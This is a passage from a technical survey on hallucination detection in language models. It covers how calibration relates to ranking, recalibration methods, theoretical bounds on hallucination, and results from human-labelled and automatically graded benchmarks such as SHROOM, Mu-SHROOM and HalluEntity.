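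Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between outputs with different confidences. The base-rate variance depends only on how often the model is right, so no uncertainty score can change it. Detector A had a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score was just the base-rate variance, 0.24. Detector B had the highest possible resolution, 0.24, which cancelled the base-rate variance, so its Brier score of 0.33 was all calibration error.

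Calibration sets the first term to zero but does not determine the second. The resolution of a calibrated score can be anywhere from 0, when all outputs get the same confidence, to $\pi(1-\pi)$, when every confidence is 0 or 1.

### The AUROC of a calibrated score

For a perfectly calibrated score, the confidences alone determine AUROC. Draw two outputs independently, with confidences $s$ and $s'$. AUROC is the chance that $s$ is higher than $s'$, counting ties as half, given that the first output is correct and the second is wrong. The chance of drawing a correct output and then a wrong one is $\pi(1-\pi)$. Because the score is calibrated, an output with confidence $s$ is correct with probability $s$, and one with confidence $s'$ is wrong with probability $1-s'$. Therefore

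$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[s(1-s')\bigl(\mathbb{1}[s>s'] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[s=s']\bigr)\Bigr]}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

Averaging over both orders of each pair gives a simpler version:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|s-s'|}{4\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

A calibrated score can therefore never rank worse than chance, and how much better it does depends on how far apart its confidences typically are. If they are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.8, AUROC is only 0.54. It rises to 0.72 if they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and to 0.83 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A calibrated score can reach an AUROC close to 1 only if it puts most outputs near 0 or 1.

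### How pooling two tasks misleads

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 easy questions and 40 of 100 hard ones. A score gives every easy answer 0.8 and every hard answer 0.4, so its ECE is 0. The overall accuracy is 0.6, so the base-rate variance is 0.24. The resolution is 0.04, because both accuracies are 0.2 away from the overall accuracy, and the Brier score is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20.

The pooled answers form 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

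| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 1,600 | Tied |
| Easy | Hard | 4,800 | Right |
| Hard | Easy | 800 | Wrong |
| Hard | Hard | 2,400 | Tied |

With ties counting half, AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71. Within each task it is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The score separates hard questions from easy ones but not wrong answers from right ones within a task. It is also calibrated within each task, so the problem would show up in per-task AUROC but not in per-task calibration.

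Pooling tasks can also hide good ranking within each task. Suppose a different score gives correct hard answers 0.9, wrong hard answers 0.8, correct easy answers 0.3 and wrong easy answers 0.2, perhaps because the easy task has longer answers and the score falls with length. The ranking is perfect within each task, but when the tasks are pooled, every correct easy answer ranks below every wrong hard one. This puts 4,800 of the 9,600 pairs in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.5. Pooled AUROC is a poor measure of ranking within a task unless the scores mean the same thing in every task.

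### What recalibration can repair

Singh and colleagues list three classic ways to recalibrate scores on labelled examples:

- Platt scaling, from 1999, fits an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, choosing $a$ and $b$ by logistic regression.
- Binning, from 2001, replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin.
- Isotonic regression, from 2002, fits the closest curve that never falls as the raw score rises. It looks like a staircase, because the method merges neighbouring examples whenever their labels run in the wrong direction.

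Platt scaling with a positive $a$ is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of the outputs' raw confidence scores and cannot change AUROC. For example, Platt scaling can turn negated perplexity into a usable probability without changing the ranking.

Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses an order. For example, five outputs sorted from lowest to highest raw confidence might be wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are misordered, so the method merges them, and the new confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. AUROC on these examples rises from 0.83 to 0.92 because the misordered pair is now tied. On new outputs, the same tie could just as well replace a correct ordering.

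Binning can create ties and reversals. If 12 of 20 examples in one bin are correct but only 11 of 20 in the bin above, the higher raw scores get the lower probability. With so few examples, the reversal probably comes from chance and will slightly harm ranking on new data. Amit and colleagues measured harm of this kind. But reversals can help when the raw order is wrong. In the last two-task example, fine bins would map 0.9 and 0.3 to 1 and the other two values to 0, and the pooled AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1.

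All recalibration methods use only the raw score. Two outputs with the same raw score therefore get the same probability, even if one is right and the other wrong. Recalibrating the score that gave 0.8 to easy answers and 0.4 to hard ones can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either task. That would require another measurement of each output, which amounts to a new score. Recalibration can turn a score that ranks well into usable probabilities, but it can't add ranking information that the score lacks.

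Calibrating during training is riskier, because it changes the confidences themselves. Label smoothing trains a classifier on softened labels, so the target confidence is always below 100%. Singh and colleagues found that in one network it lowered ECE from 4.80% to 3.93%, while AUROC fell from 90% to 78%. Their explanation is that an overconfident classifier can improve its ECE just by lowering all its confidences, which pushes the confidences of correct and incorrect predictions closer together.

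Calibration and separation can improve together. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, first train a network to separate classes and then calibrate it. Adding this to one existing calibration method cut ECE from 25.9% to 7.9% on a set of images with uneven class sizes, and raised their measure of separation from 94.4 to 95.0. Accuracy also rose, from 49% to 56%, so part of the gain came from a better classifier. They also say that common calibration methods often weaken separation, but on that set, two of the six methods they class purely as calibration methods lowered the measure compared with ordinary training, and four raised it. Both studies used image classifiers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

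### When language models are calibrated over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer is often calibrated, and proposes an explanation. The result needs explaining because next-token training rewards a model for matching the wording of its training text, which gives no obvious reason for its confidence in meaning to be calibrated.

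One way to measure a model's confidence is to sample 50 answers to a question and group them by meaning. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as correct on the question if that group has the right answer. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the largest group is right on about 70% of the questions where it holds 70% of the samples.

Their explanation starts from a model that breaks this rule. Suppose that on many questions its largest group holds 70% of the samples, but that group is right on only 60% of those questions. Lowering the probability of every wording in that group on those questions would reduce the training loss. Training should produce an improvement this simple if the model can make the adjustment. To do so, the model needs an internal estimate, before it writes the first token, of how likely it is to end up giving each answer,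 but it doesn't need information about which answer is right.

Only part of this argument has a proof. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this type remains. They assume that training finds improvements that are easy to learn, and earlier work proves a weaker version of this assumption. They also prove that the adjustment needs only a small addition to the model if the model can track its chances of reaching the favoured answer throughout the text. It is still a conjecture that training would learn this addition.

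The theory predicts that base models, which have had only next-token training, are calibrated when they answer directly. This largely held in more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, using four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models, including those below a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

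Two common practices can break this calibration. One is further training that rewards preferred answers, which often made models overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The other is step-by-step reasoning, because the model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

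In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Models that learned this more easily tended to be better calibrated. The theory doesn't cover questions unlike the training text, and they expect it to fail, for example, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

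The finding concerns only calibration. A small model can be calibrated even if all its confidences fall between 0.2 and 0.4, but it would then rank its answers poorly.

### What weak ranking costs

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, used a simulation to estimate how much limited ranking ability harms a calibrated model. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, with confidences chosen to resemble those Nakkiran and colleagues reported. They drew scores for correct answers from a distribution skewed towards 1 and scores for wrong answers from one skewed towards 0, with a large overlap between the two. Isotonic regression then made the scores almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining harm came from the overlap. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71.

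They then withheld every answer below a threshold and raised the threshold until only 5% of the questions had received a wrong answer. This discarded 52% of the system's correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share discarded was still about 28%, and it dropped below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95 or more. In their review of published results, AUROCs on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

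The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those withheld, so it is easier to meet than it may sound. After the cut, the system answers about 41% of the questions, 36% correctly and 5% wrongly, so roughly one released answer in eight is still wrong. With the same two distributions, the hospital that wanted 95% of its released answers to be correct would have to discard about 97% of the correct answers. That figure depends on the shape of the assumed distributions near 1, so it illustrates the risk but is not a reliable estimate.

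AUROC alone doesn't determine how many correct answers are lost either. Suppose one calibrated score identifies 42% of the errors with certainty, another identifies 42% of the correct answers with certainty, and each gives all remaining answers the same value. Both have an AUROC of 0.71. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, meeting the same 5% target means losing 66% of the correct answers with the first score and 46% with the second. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and lost answers.

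### Whether the information is there to find

The simulation shows what follows from a given amount of overlap, but not whether that overlap is unavoidable. Yona and colleagues conjecture that it may be at least partly unavoidable because models may lack the information needed to tell their true answers from their false ones.

Probes trained to detect truth transfer poorly to new data. Researchers trained models to confess to misbehaviour, but this skill did not extend to hallucinations. No leading model combines high coverage with few errors on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. Most answer almost everything and make many errors, while the more cautious ones lose many correct answers.

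All of this fits the conjecture, but it also fits a less pessimistic explanation that Yona and colleagues discuss. Models may represent the truth of their statements in ways that current methods fail to read. A probe that fails on new data may have learned the wrong features. The AUROC of 0.79 is for one score, and they cite no published result that sets an upper limit for all possible scores. They reply that better probes would help only if a universal representation of truth exists for the whole range of rare facts, which they doubt. That requirement seems too strong, because a detector for drug names, for example, would only have to work on drug names.

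Training can improve ranking. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples from seven tasks, including examples of judging its own answers. Its average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Training the same model with DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made its confidence less reliable, which agrees with the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues. The improvement from fine-tuning is only modest evidence against the conjecture, because the training data covered the test tasks, some of those tasks were as simple as sorting news articles by topic, and fine-tuning may have added information that the original model lacked.

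*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting hallucinations is equivalent to identifying a language from examples, a classic problem in learning theory. If a detector is trained only on correct statements, detection is impossible for most collections of possible languages. If it is also trained on incorrect statements labelled by experts, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The theorem supports training on labelled errors, but it doesn't predict how well a detector will rank a real model's outputs.

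### Why calibrated models hallucinate, and what that means for detection

A well-known theorem can look like proof that detection must fail. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. They assume ideal conditions: every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and the training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. Even then, with high probability,

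$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{MF} - \text{Mis} - \varepsilon.$$

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. Mis measures miscalibration. The term $\varepsilon$ is small when there is plenty of training data and there are far more possible false statements than true ones.

The share of facts that appear only once in a large sample matters because it approximates the share of future facts that will be new, a result called the Good–Turing estimate. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model gives new statements a total probability of about 20%. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model's probabilities don't separate the true ones from the false ones, so it hallucinates about 20% of the time.

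Calibration, in the unusual sense used here, compares the probability that a model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in real text. It does not measure stated confidence in an answer. A model that generates every possible statement with equal probability counts as calibrated, even though nearly all of its statements are false and its probabilities can't distinguish the few true ones.

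Kalai and Vempala construct another calibrated model to show that their bound can't be much improved, and its probabilities detect hallucinations almost perfectly. The model memorises the training facts and repeats them most of the time, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. Suppose there are 300 different training facts and a million unseen statements, and the model picks an unseen one 20% of the time. Each training fact then has a probability of about 0.003, and each unseen statement has a probability of 0.0000002. A threshold between the two catches every hallucination, and the only false alarms are the rare unseen statements that happen to be true. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model hallucinates, without limiting how well a score can detect the hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala say that their result is consistent with work in which models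 detect their own hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They also link generation to a form of detection. Their test mixes valid responses from the training data with an equal number of random errors, and classifies a response as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If $V$ is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, $E$ the smallest number of possible errors, and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration, then

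$$\text{generation error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

When the last two terms are small, a model whose probabilities classify responses badly must make many errors when it generates text. But a high error rate doesn't prove that the probabilities are uninformative.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is not calibrated in their sense. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) adds that tests scored only on accuracy reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

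The classification test is also easier than real detection. The test uses random errors, so the model will have given most of them very little probability. A real detector has to judge errors that the model wrote itself, which tend to be ones it gave high probability.

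## Studies that compare scores with human judgements

Measuring how much the scores of true and false outputs overlap requires labelled outputs, and the earliest evidence came from systems built for one task. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021), Xiao and Wang studied image captioning and data-to-text generation, in which a model turns a table of facts into a sentence. Hallucinations became more common as the model's uncertainty rose. Epistemic uncertainty, the part due to missing knowledge, predicted them better than aleatoric or total uncertainty.

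### Translations that lose contact with the source

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins made the next important comparison in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2023). They trained an ordinary German–English translation system and used ten detection methods to pick 3,415 suspicious translations from a pool of 1.8 million. Professional annotators labelled 323 of these as hallucinations, 1,044 as lesser errors and 2,048 as correct. Only severe errors detached from the source counted as hallucinations, so the invented platform number in the earlier train example would probably have counted as a lesser error.

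Length-normalised log-probability beat the detectors designed specifically for hallucinations. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, then used the same data (released before the 2023 publication) to look for a better detector. They tried measuring how much the source sentence contributed to the translation. If a system writes "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a sentence about the view from a window, the source probably had little influence on the output.

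ALTI+ splits the computation in each layer into contributions from individual tokens. It combines these across layers to estimate the source's share of the contributions to each generated token, as opposed to the share from the translation so far. The score is the source's average share across the tokens of the translation. The table compares this score with the log-probability and two external models: COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a reference, and LaBSE, which compares the meanings of the source and the translation.

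| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall | AUROC, fully detached only | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

Source contribution more than doubled the precision for translations entirely unsupported by the source. It barely helped detect hallucinations in general, probably because averaging the score over the whole translation hides an unsupported passage among well-supported words.

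Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.83, but its precision of 13.9% was not much higher than the 9.5% share of hallucinations in this set. To find 90% of the hallucinations, a reviewer would have to read about 2,090 of the 3,415 translations using log-probability, or about 1,120 using LaBSE. Lesser errors had much the same log-probabilities as correct translations, so the score mainly detected translations detached from the source and would not have been much use for finding ordinary mistranslations.

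In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) had three bilingual annotators label 423 German–English and 408 English–Chinese translations. They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it contained large passages unrelated to the source. The translation system's own probability was no better than chance at detecting hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.377 for German–English and 0.498 for English–Chinese. In German–English, hallucinations usually had higher probabilities than the other translations.

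The choice of text is the most likely explanation for the gap. Guerreiro and colleagues used sentences held out from the same data as the training set, whereas Xu and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar text, taken from European Union legislation for German and TED talks for English. On reading the examples, Xu and colleagues found that faithful translations with rare words could have low probabilities, while hallucinations made of common words could have high ones. The two groups also selected suspicious translations in different ways, which may account for some of the gap.

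Xu and colleagues also questioned the idea that hallucinations draw less on the source. They produced hallucinations by misspelling words, changing capitals or inserting a stray token in the input, and found that the source's total contribution was slightly higher than for normal translations. But the system relied on a few source tokens, especially near the beginning, and kept relying on the same ones as it wrote instead of moving through the sentence.

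They used these patterns to build a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters and trained it on about 1,000 artificial examples. On the human-labelled translations, it had AUROCs of 0.914 and 0.965, which fell to 0.766 and 0.800 without the features that measured whether the pattern stayed fixed. In a more realistic trial on 10,000 news sentences, 9 of the 20 translations it ranked as most suspicious were hallucinations. That is a useful result for such a rare error, but the method needs access to the system's internal computations and a separate source text, which a question answered from memory doesn't have.

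### SHROOM: three tasks and five annotators

The 2024 SHROOM contest was a broader test. Mickus and colleagues collected 4,000 English outputs: 1,500 definitions of words in context, 1,500 translations and 1,000 paraphrases. They set aside 1,000 for development and 3,000 for testing, and chose fluent outputs so that bad grammar would not reveal the errors.

For each output, five paid annotators answered yes or no to the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?", and the majority vote became the label. An output could be less specific than the reference, or be inferred from it, without counting as a hallucination. For definitions and translations, the reference was the intended answer, so detectors could compare the output with a correct answer, which they would not have in ordinary use.

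The contest had two tracks, only one of which identified the model that generated each output. The organisers used the same baseline in both. They asked a separate model, Mistral 7B Instruct, to judge whether the reference supported the output. According to *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024), the hallucination probability was the probability of "no" if the judge answered "no", and one minus the probability of "yes" if it answered "yes". Any other answer got a random label and a probability of 0.5. The baseline therefore measured the judge's confidence rather than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

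The table gives accuracy and Spearman's rho with the share of annotators who saw a hallucination (the contest's "calibration").

| System | Accuracy, model withheld | Rho, model withheld | Accuracy, model identified | Rho, model identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not hallucination" | 0.593 | – | 0.633 | – |
| Baseline | 0.697 | 0.403 | 0.745 | 0.488 |
| Halu-NLP | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.806 | 0.715 |
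| HaRMoNEE | 0.814 | 0.626 | 0.813 | 0.699 |
| Skoltech | 0.684 | 0.674 | 0.557 | −0.011 |
| CAISA | 0.677 | −0.430 | 0.567 | −0.100 |

Halu-NLP had the highest accuracy on the track where teams didn't have the model that generated the text, and HaRMoNEE had the highest on the track where they did. Most of the leading teams fine-tuned a model for the task or combined several detectors. Teams that submitted more entries tended to rank higher, so some of their advantage may have come from more attempts.

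When the generating model was withheld, Skoltech and CAISA had almost the same accuracy but very different values of rho. Skoltech's rho was far above the baseline's although its accuracy was slightly lower, as would happen if a good score had a badly placed threshold. CAISA's rho was negative. The team may have submitted the probability of the opposite label, in which case reversing the scores would have given a rho of 0.430. These two teams were exceptions, since accuracy and rho had a rank correlation across teams of 0.909 on one track and 0.949 on the other.

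#### What access to the model added

Teams gained little visible benefit from being told which model generated the text. The best accuracy was 0.813 on the track that identified the model and 0.847 on the one that did not, although the baseline did better on the first. The tracks used different outputs, so the gap does not show that knowing the model was harmful. But the 38 teams that entered both tracks ranked very similarly in each (rank correlation 0.884), which Mickus and colleagues take as tentative evidence that teams could not make good use of the additional information.

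Few teams in SHROOM used the generator's own token probabilities, and the overview does not report their scores separately, either overall or by task. SHROOM therefore shows that text-based detectors can do well when they have a reference, but it provides almost no evidence of how well white-box scores would have done on the same outputs.

Grigoriadou and colleagues report results by task for a system that used only text, even on the track that identified the generator. The system used a vote among three small classifiers, and its accuracy was 0.861 for paraphrases, 0.828 for translations and 0.730 for definitions. The researchers attribute this order to how closely checking a paraphrase resembles what their classifiers had learned to do. Hallucinations were also rarest among the paraphrases, so a detector could score well there by seldom flagging anything.

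Definitions would have been an especially interesting test for white-box scores because a definition model must rely partly on what it learned in training, and token probabilities might reveal gaps in that knowledge. A translation or paraphrase system has the necessary meaning in its input.

### How disagreement limits the best possible score

The five annotators split three to two on 29% to 32% of SHROOM's outputs, depending on the track and the portion of the data. The label for one item depended on whether annotators took "cigarette" to cover anything a person can smoke or to imply tobacco. Reasonable people can disagree about that, and no detector can predict every such vote.

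These splits limit accuracy. Suppose that on each split item, a random annotator has a 60% chance of favouring one side. Given a three-to-two vote, the chance that this side won is also 60%. Even a detector given every item's underlying odds would then match the label on 60% of the split items. If it made no mistakes on the other 70% of the data, its accuracy would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88. The best team reached 0.847, which Mickus and colleagues note is about the score a system would get by classifying the clear cases correctly and guessing on the rest.

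A similar limit applies to rho. Let $p$ be the chance that a random annotator calls an output a hallucination, and let $\hat{p}$ be the share who do so in a panel of $n$. The share varies partly because outputs differ and partly because of who happened to be on the panel:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \text{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}.$$

A detector that reported $p$ exactly would have this correlation with the observed shares:

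$$\text{corr}(p, \hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/n}}.$$

If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 1/6, so the correlation becomes $\sqrt{n/(n+2)}$. Spearman's rho has the same value because $p$ and the vote counts are both evenly spread.

| Annotators per output | Highest expected rho |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
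| 3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.93 |

With five annotators, even a detector whose scores perfectly matched human opinion would reach a rho of about 0.85. Very little of the shortfall from 1 comes from having only six possible shares, because a detector that gave every output a different score could still reach 0.986 if the shares were evenly spread and had no sampling error.

The limit is higher when annotators disagree less. If half the outputs had a $p$ of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the highest expected rho with five annotators would be 0.89. SHROOM's votes do not follow either pattern exactly, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that Halu-NLP's 0.770 is much closer to the maximum than it would be if the maximum were 1.

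### Mu-SHROOM: marking the exact words

Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 contest, used answers from 38 open models in 14 languages (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). The organisers wrote factual questions from Wikipedia pages, generated several answers to each and picked one by hand, favouring answers that seemed to contain a hallucination. At least three annotators then marked the smallest stretches of text that would have to change for the answer to agree with Wikipedia.

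Annotators often disagreed about where a hallucination began and ended. To measure agreement, the organisers took all the characters that anyone had marked, calculated the share that each annotator had marked, and averaged these shares. The average ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. English answers had up to 12 annotators, and this measure tends to fall with more annotators because a character marked by only one person lowers everyone else's share. This explains part, but not all, of the low English figure.

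Disagreement among annotators was not the main reason detectors failed. Across languages, annotators' agreement on an answer had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.37 with the detectors' overlap score, intersection-over-union (IoU), and 0.04 to 0.27 with rho.

#### Results for white-box scores

Unlike the SHROOM overview, this contest provides direct evidence on token probabilities. The organisers released the models' answers along with their logits, the raw values from which a model computes its probabilities. In *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Rykov, Olisov and colleagues (2025) computed each token's probability, entropy and CCP. A small classifier trained on human labels then used the scores of each token and its neighbours to estimate the chance that the token belonged to a hallucination.

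The study also included a text-based detector, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that read each answer alongside Wikipedia summaries found by a web search. The table gives averages over all 14 languages.

| Method | IoU | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.431 | 0.395 |
| Token entropy | 0.426 | 0.403 |
| CCP | 0.432 | 0.404 |
| All three white-box scores | 0.457 | 0.437 |
| Text-based detector with Wikipedia | 0.566 | 0.575 |
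| White-box and text-based combined | 0.581 | 0.529 |

The three white-box scores performed nearly equally well, and combining them helped only a little. The white-box classifier's result is still respectable, given that it used no outside text. For comparison, GPT-4o was given Wikipedia text and three worked examples, and had an IoU of 0.491 and a rho of 0.468.

But looking up the facts worked much better, and the white-box scores added little to it. The combined system gained 0.015 in IoU over the text-based detector but lost 0.046 in rho. Choosing the combination for both measures instead of IoU alone gave an IoU of 0.577 and a rho of 0.583, each about 0.01 higher than the text-based detector. That gain required separate settings for each language. With the same settings for all languages, the combination did worse than the text-based detector alone.

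The white-box classifier also depended heavily on having labels in the language being tested. Its average IoU was 0.50 in the ten languages with labelled development data and 0.35 in the other four (Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi). The combined system averaged about 0.58 in both groups, so the gap was not simply due to those four languages being harder. The classifier's mapping from token scores to hallucinations seems to have been partly specific to the languages and models in its training data.

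Two other teams, DeepPavlov and one from Howard University, relied on white-box methods and entered every language. The Howard team searched the sequence of logits for anomalies. The table shows both teams' results in three languages, along with the scores for marking every character as a hallucination.

| Team | Arabic IoU / rho | Catalan IoU / rho | Czech IoU / rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked team | 0.670 / 0.649 | 0.721 / 0.778 | 0.543 / 0.556 |
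| DeepPavlov | 0.563 / 0.575 | 0.418 / 0.674 | 0.342 / 0.319 |
| Howard University | 0.214 / 0.384 | 0.273 / 0.375 | 0.298 / 0.307 |
| Mark everything | 0.361 / 0.007 | 0.242 / 0.060 | 0.263 / 0.100 |

In Catalan, DeepPavlov's rho was not far below the winner's, but its IoU was much lower. In Arabic, the Howard University system ranked characters moderately well yet had a lower IoU than marking every character would give. As with Skoltech in SHROOM, the scores contained information that was lost in the final yes-or-no decisions. But ATLANTIS, a team that used retrieval and prompting, won in Spanish with an IoU of 0.53 and a rho of 0.01. It marked roughly the right places, but its probabilities did not track how sure the annotators were.

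Just over half of the submissions to the contest used retrieval, and a random one of these had about a 70% chance of a higher IoU than a random submission without it. The order of closely ranked teams is unreliable, because neighbouring teams often swapped ranks when the organisers resampled the test answers.

### When another model scores the text

White-box scores are meant to use the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, but some human-labelled collections include text written by people, for which no such probabilities exist. For the 2026 contest on text about images, Vázquez and colleagues included 400 answers per language, about a third of the test set, that people had written with deliberate errors. Several teams instead ran the text through an open model of their choice and trained a detector on its probabilities or hidden states.

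The best systems in that contest averaged a rho of 0.58 and an IoU of 0.51 over four languages. The ranking was again unstable, with the top English team placing anywhere from first to tenth in 95% of resampled test sets. Systems also marked no hallucinations in too many answers, 31% to 46% depending on the language, compared with only 16% to 26% for annotators.

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) apply standard white-box scores to another model's text. Their dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 ChatGPT biographies divided into 18,785 short units, which they call entities. They had GPT-4o transfer existing true-or-false labels for individual facts to the matching words, then corrected the results by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is correct and the place is a hallucination. In total,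 15% of the units were hallucinated.

The token probabilities came from seventeen open models, none of which had written the biographies. The choice of score mattered more than the model's size or family. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with precision and recall at the threshold that best balanced them.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
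| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Probability and entropy flagged far too many units, and their precision was barely above the 15% expected from flagging units at random. CCP did no better at its chosen threshold, where it flagged every unit. It did much better in the biography experiment by Fadeeva and colleagues, but in that experiment each model scored its own text and the units were whole claims. In HalluEntity, Llama scored text written by ChatGPT, so a word may be improbable only because Llama would have phrased the sentence differently.

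SAR weights each token by its relevance, as TokenSAR does. Focus modifies probability and entropy by scoring only keywords, adjusting the probabilities for how common each word is, and adding uncertainty from earlier tokens in proportion to the attention they receive.

Part of Focus's lead may come from the type and position of words rather than from uncertainty about the facts. Yeh and colleagues labelled neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct by rule, so a score that ignores function words avoids many false alarms even if it detects no false facts. Hallucination rates also rose from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 36% in the last six, and a score that passes uncertainty forward will tend to rise too. Comparing names only with other names, and late words only with other late words, would show how much of the 0.78 reflects uncertainty about the facts.

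## Automatically graded comparisons across tasks, and the bias in their grading

People can label only a limited number of outputs, so large comparisons of uncertainty scores mostly use software to grade them, such as a measure of word overlap or another language model. This lets researchers cover many more tasks, but the software's grading mistakes affect every result.

### A different winner on each dataset

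Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 scores on four datasets. RAGTruth has human labels, while the other three come from HalluLens and use Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. PreciseWikiQA contains questions about short facts from Wikipedia. LongWiki questions require long answers, which the judge checks claim by claim. NonExistentRefusal contains questions about things that don't exist.

The AUROCs in the table are averaged over the three models. Eccentricity is a black-box score that measures how spread out several sampled answers are. This version measures spread by how much the answers contradict one another.

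| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CoCoA | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Attention Score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Eccentricity | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
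| Output length in tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Of the uncertainty scores in the table, Attention Score did best on RAGTruth and Eccentricity did best on LongWiki, but each did worse than chance on the other dataset.

Agnimo and colleagues compared the full orderings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of scores that keep their order from one setting to another minus the share that swap. For a given model, tau between datasets averaged 0.09 to 0.13. A tau of 0.10 means that 55% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The order carried over better between models on the same dataset, with a tau of 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. Developers therefore have almost no reason to expect a score that does well on factual questions to do well on summaries of supplied documents.

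Three of the leading scores, sequence probability, CCP and CoCoA, ranked the responses very similarly, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.78. The extra computation for CCP or CoCoA often changed the ranking little.

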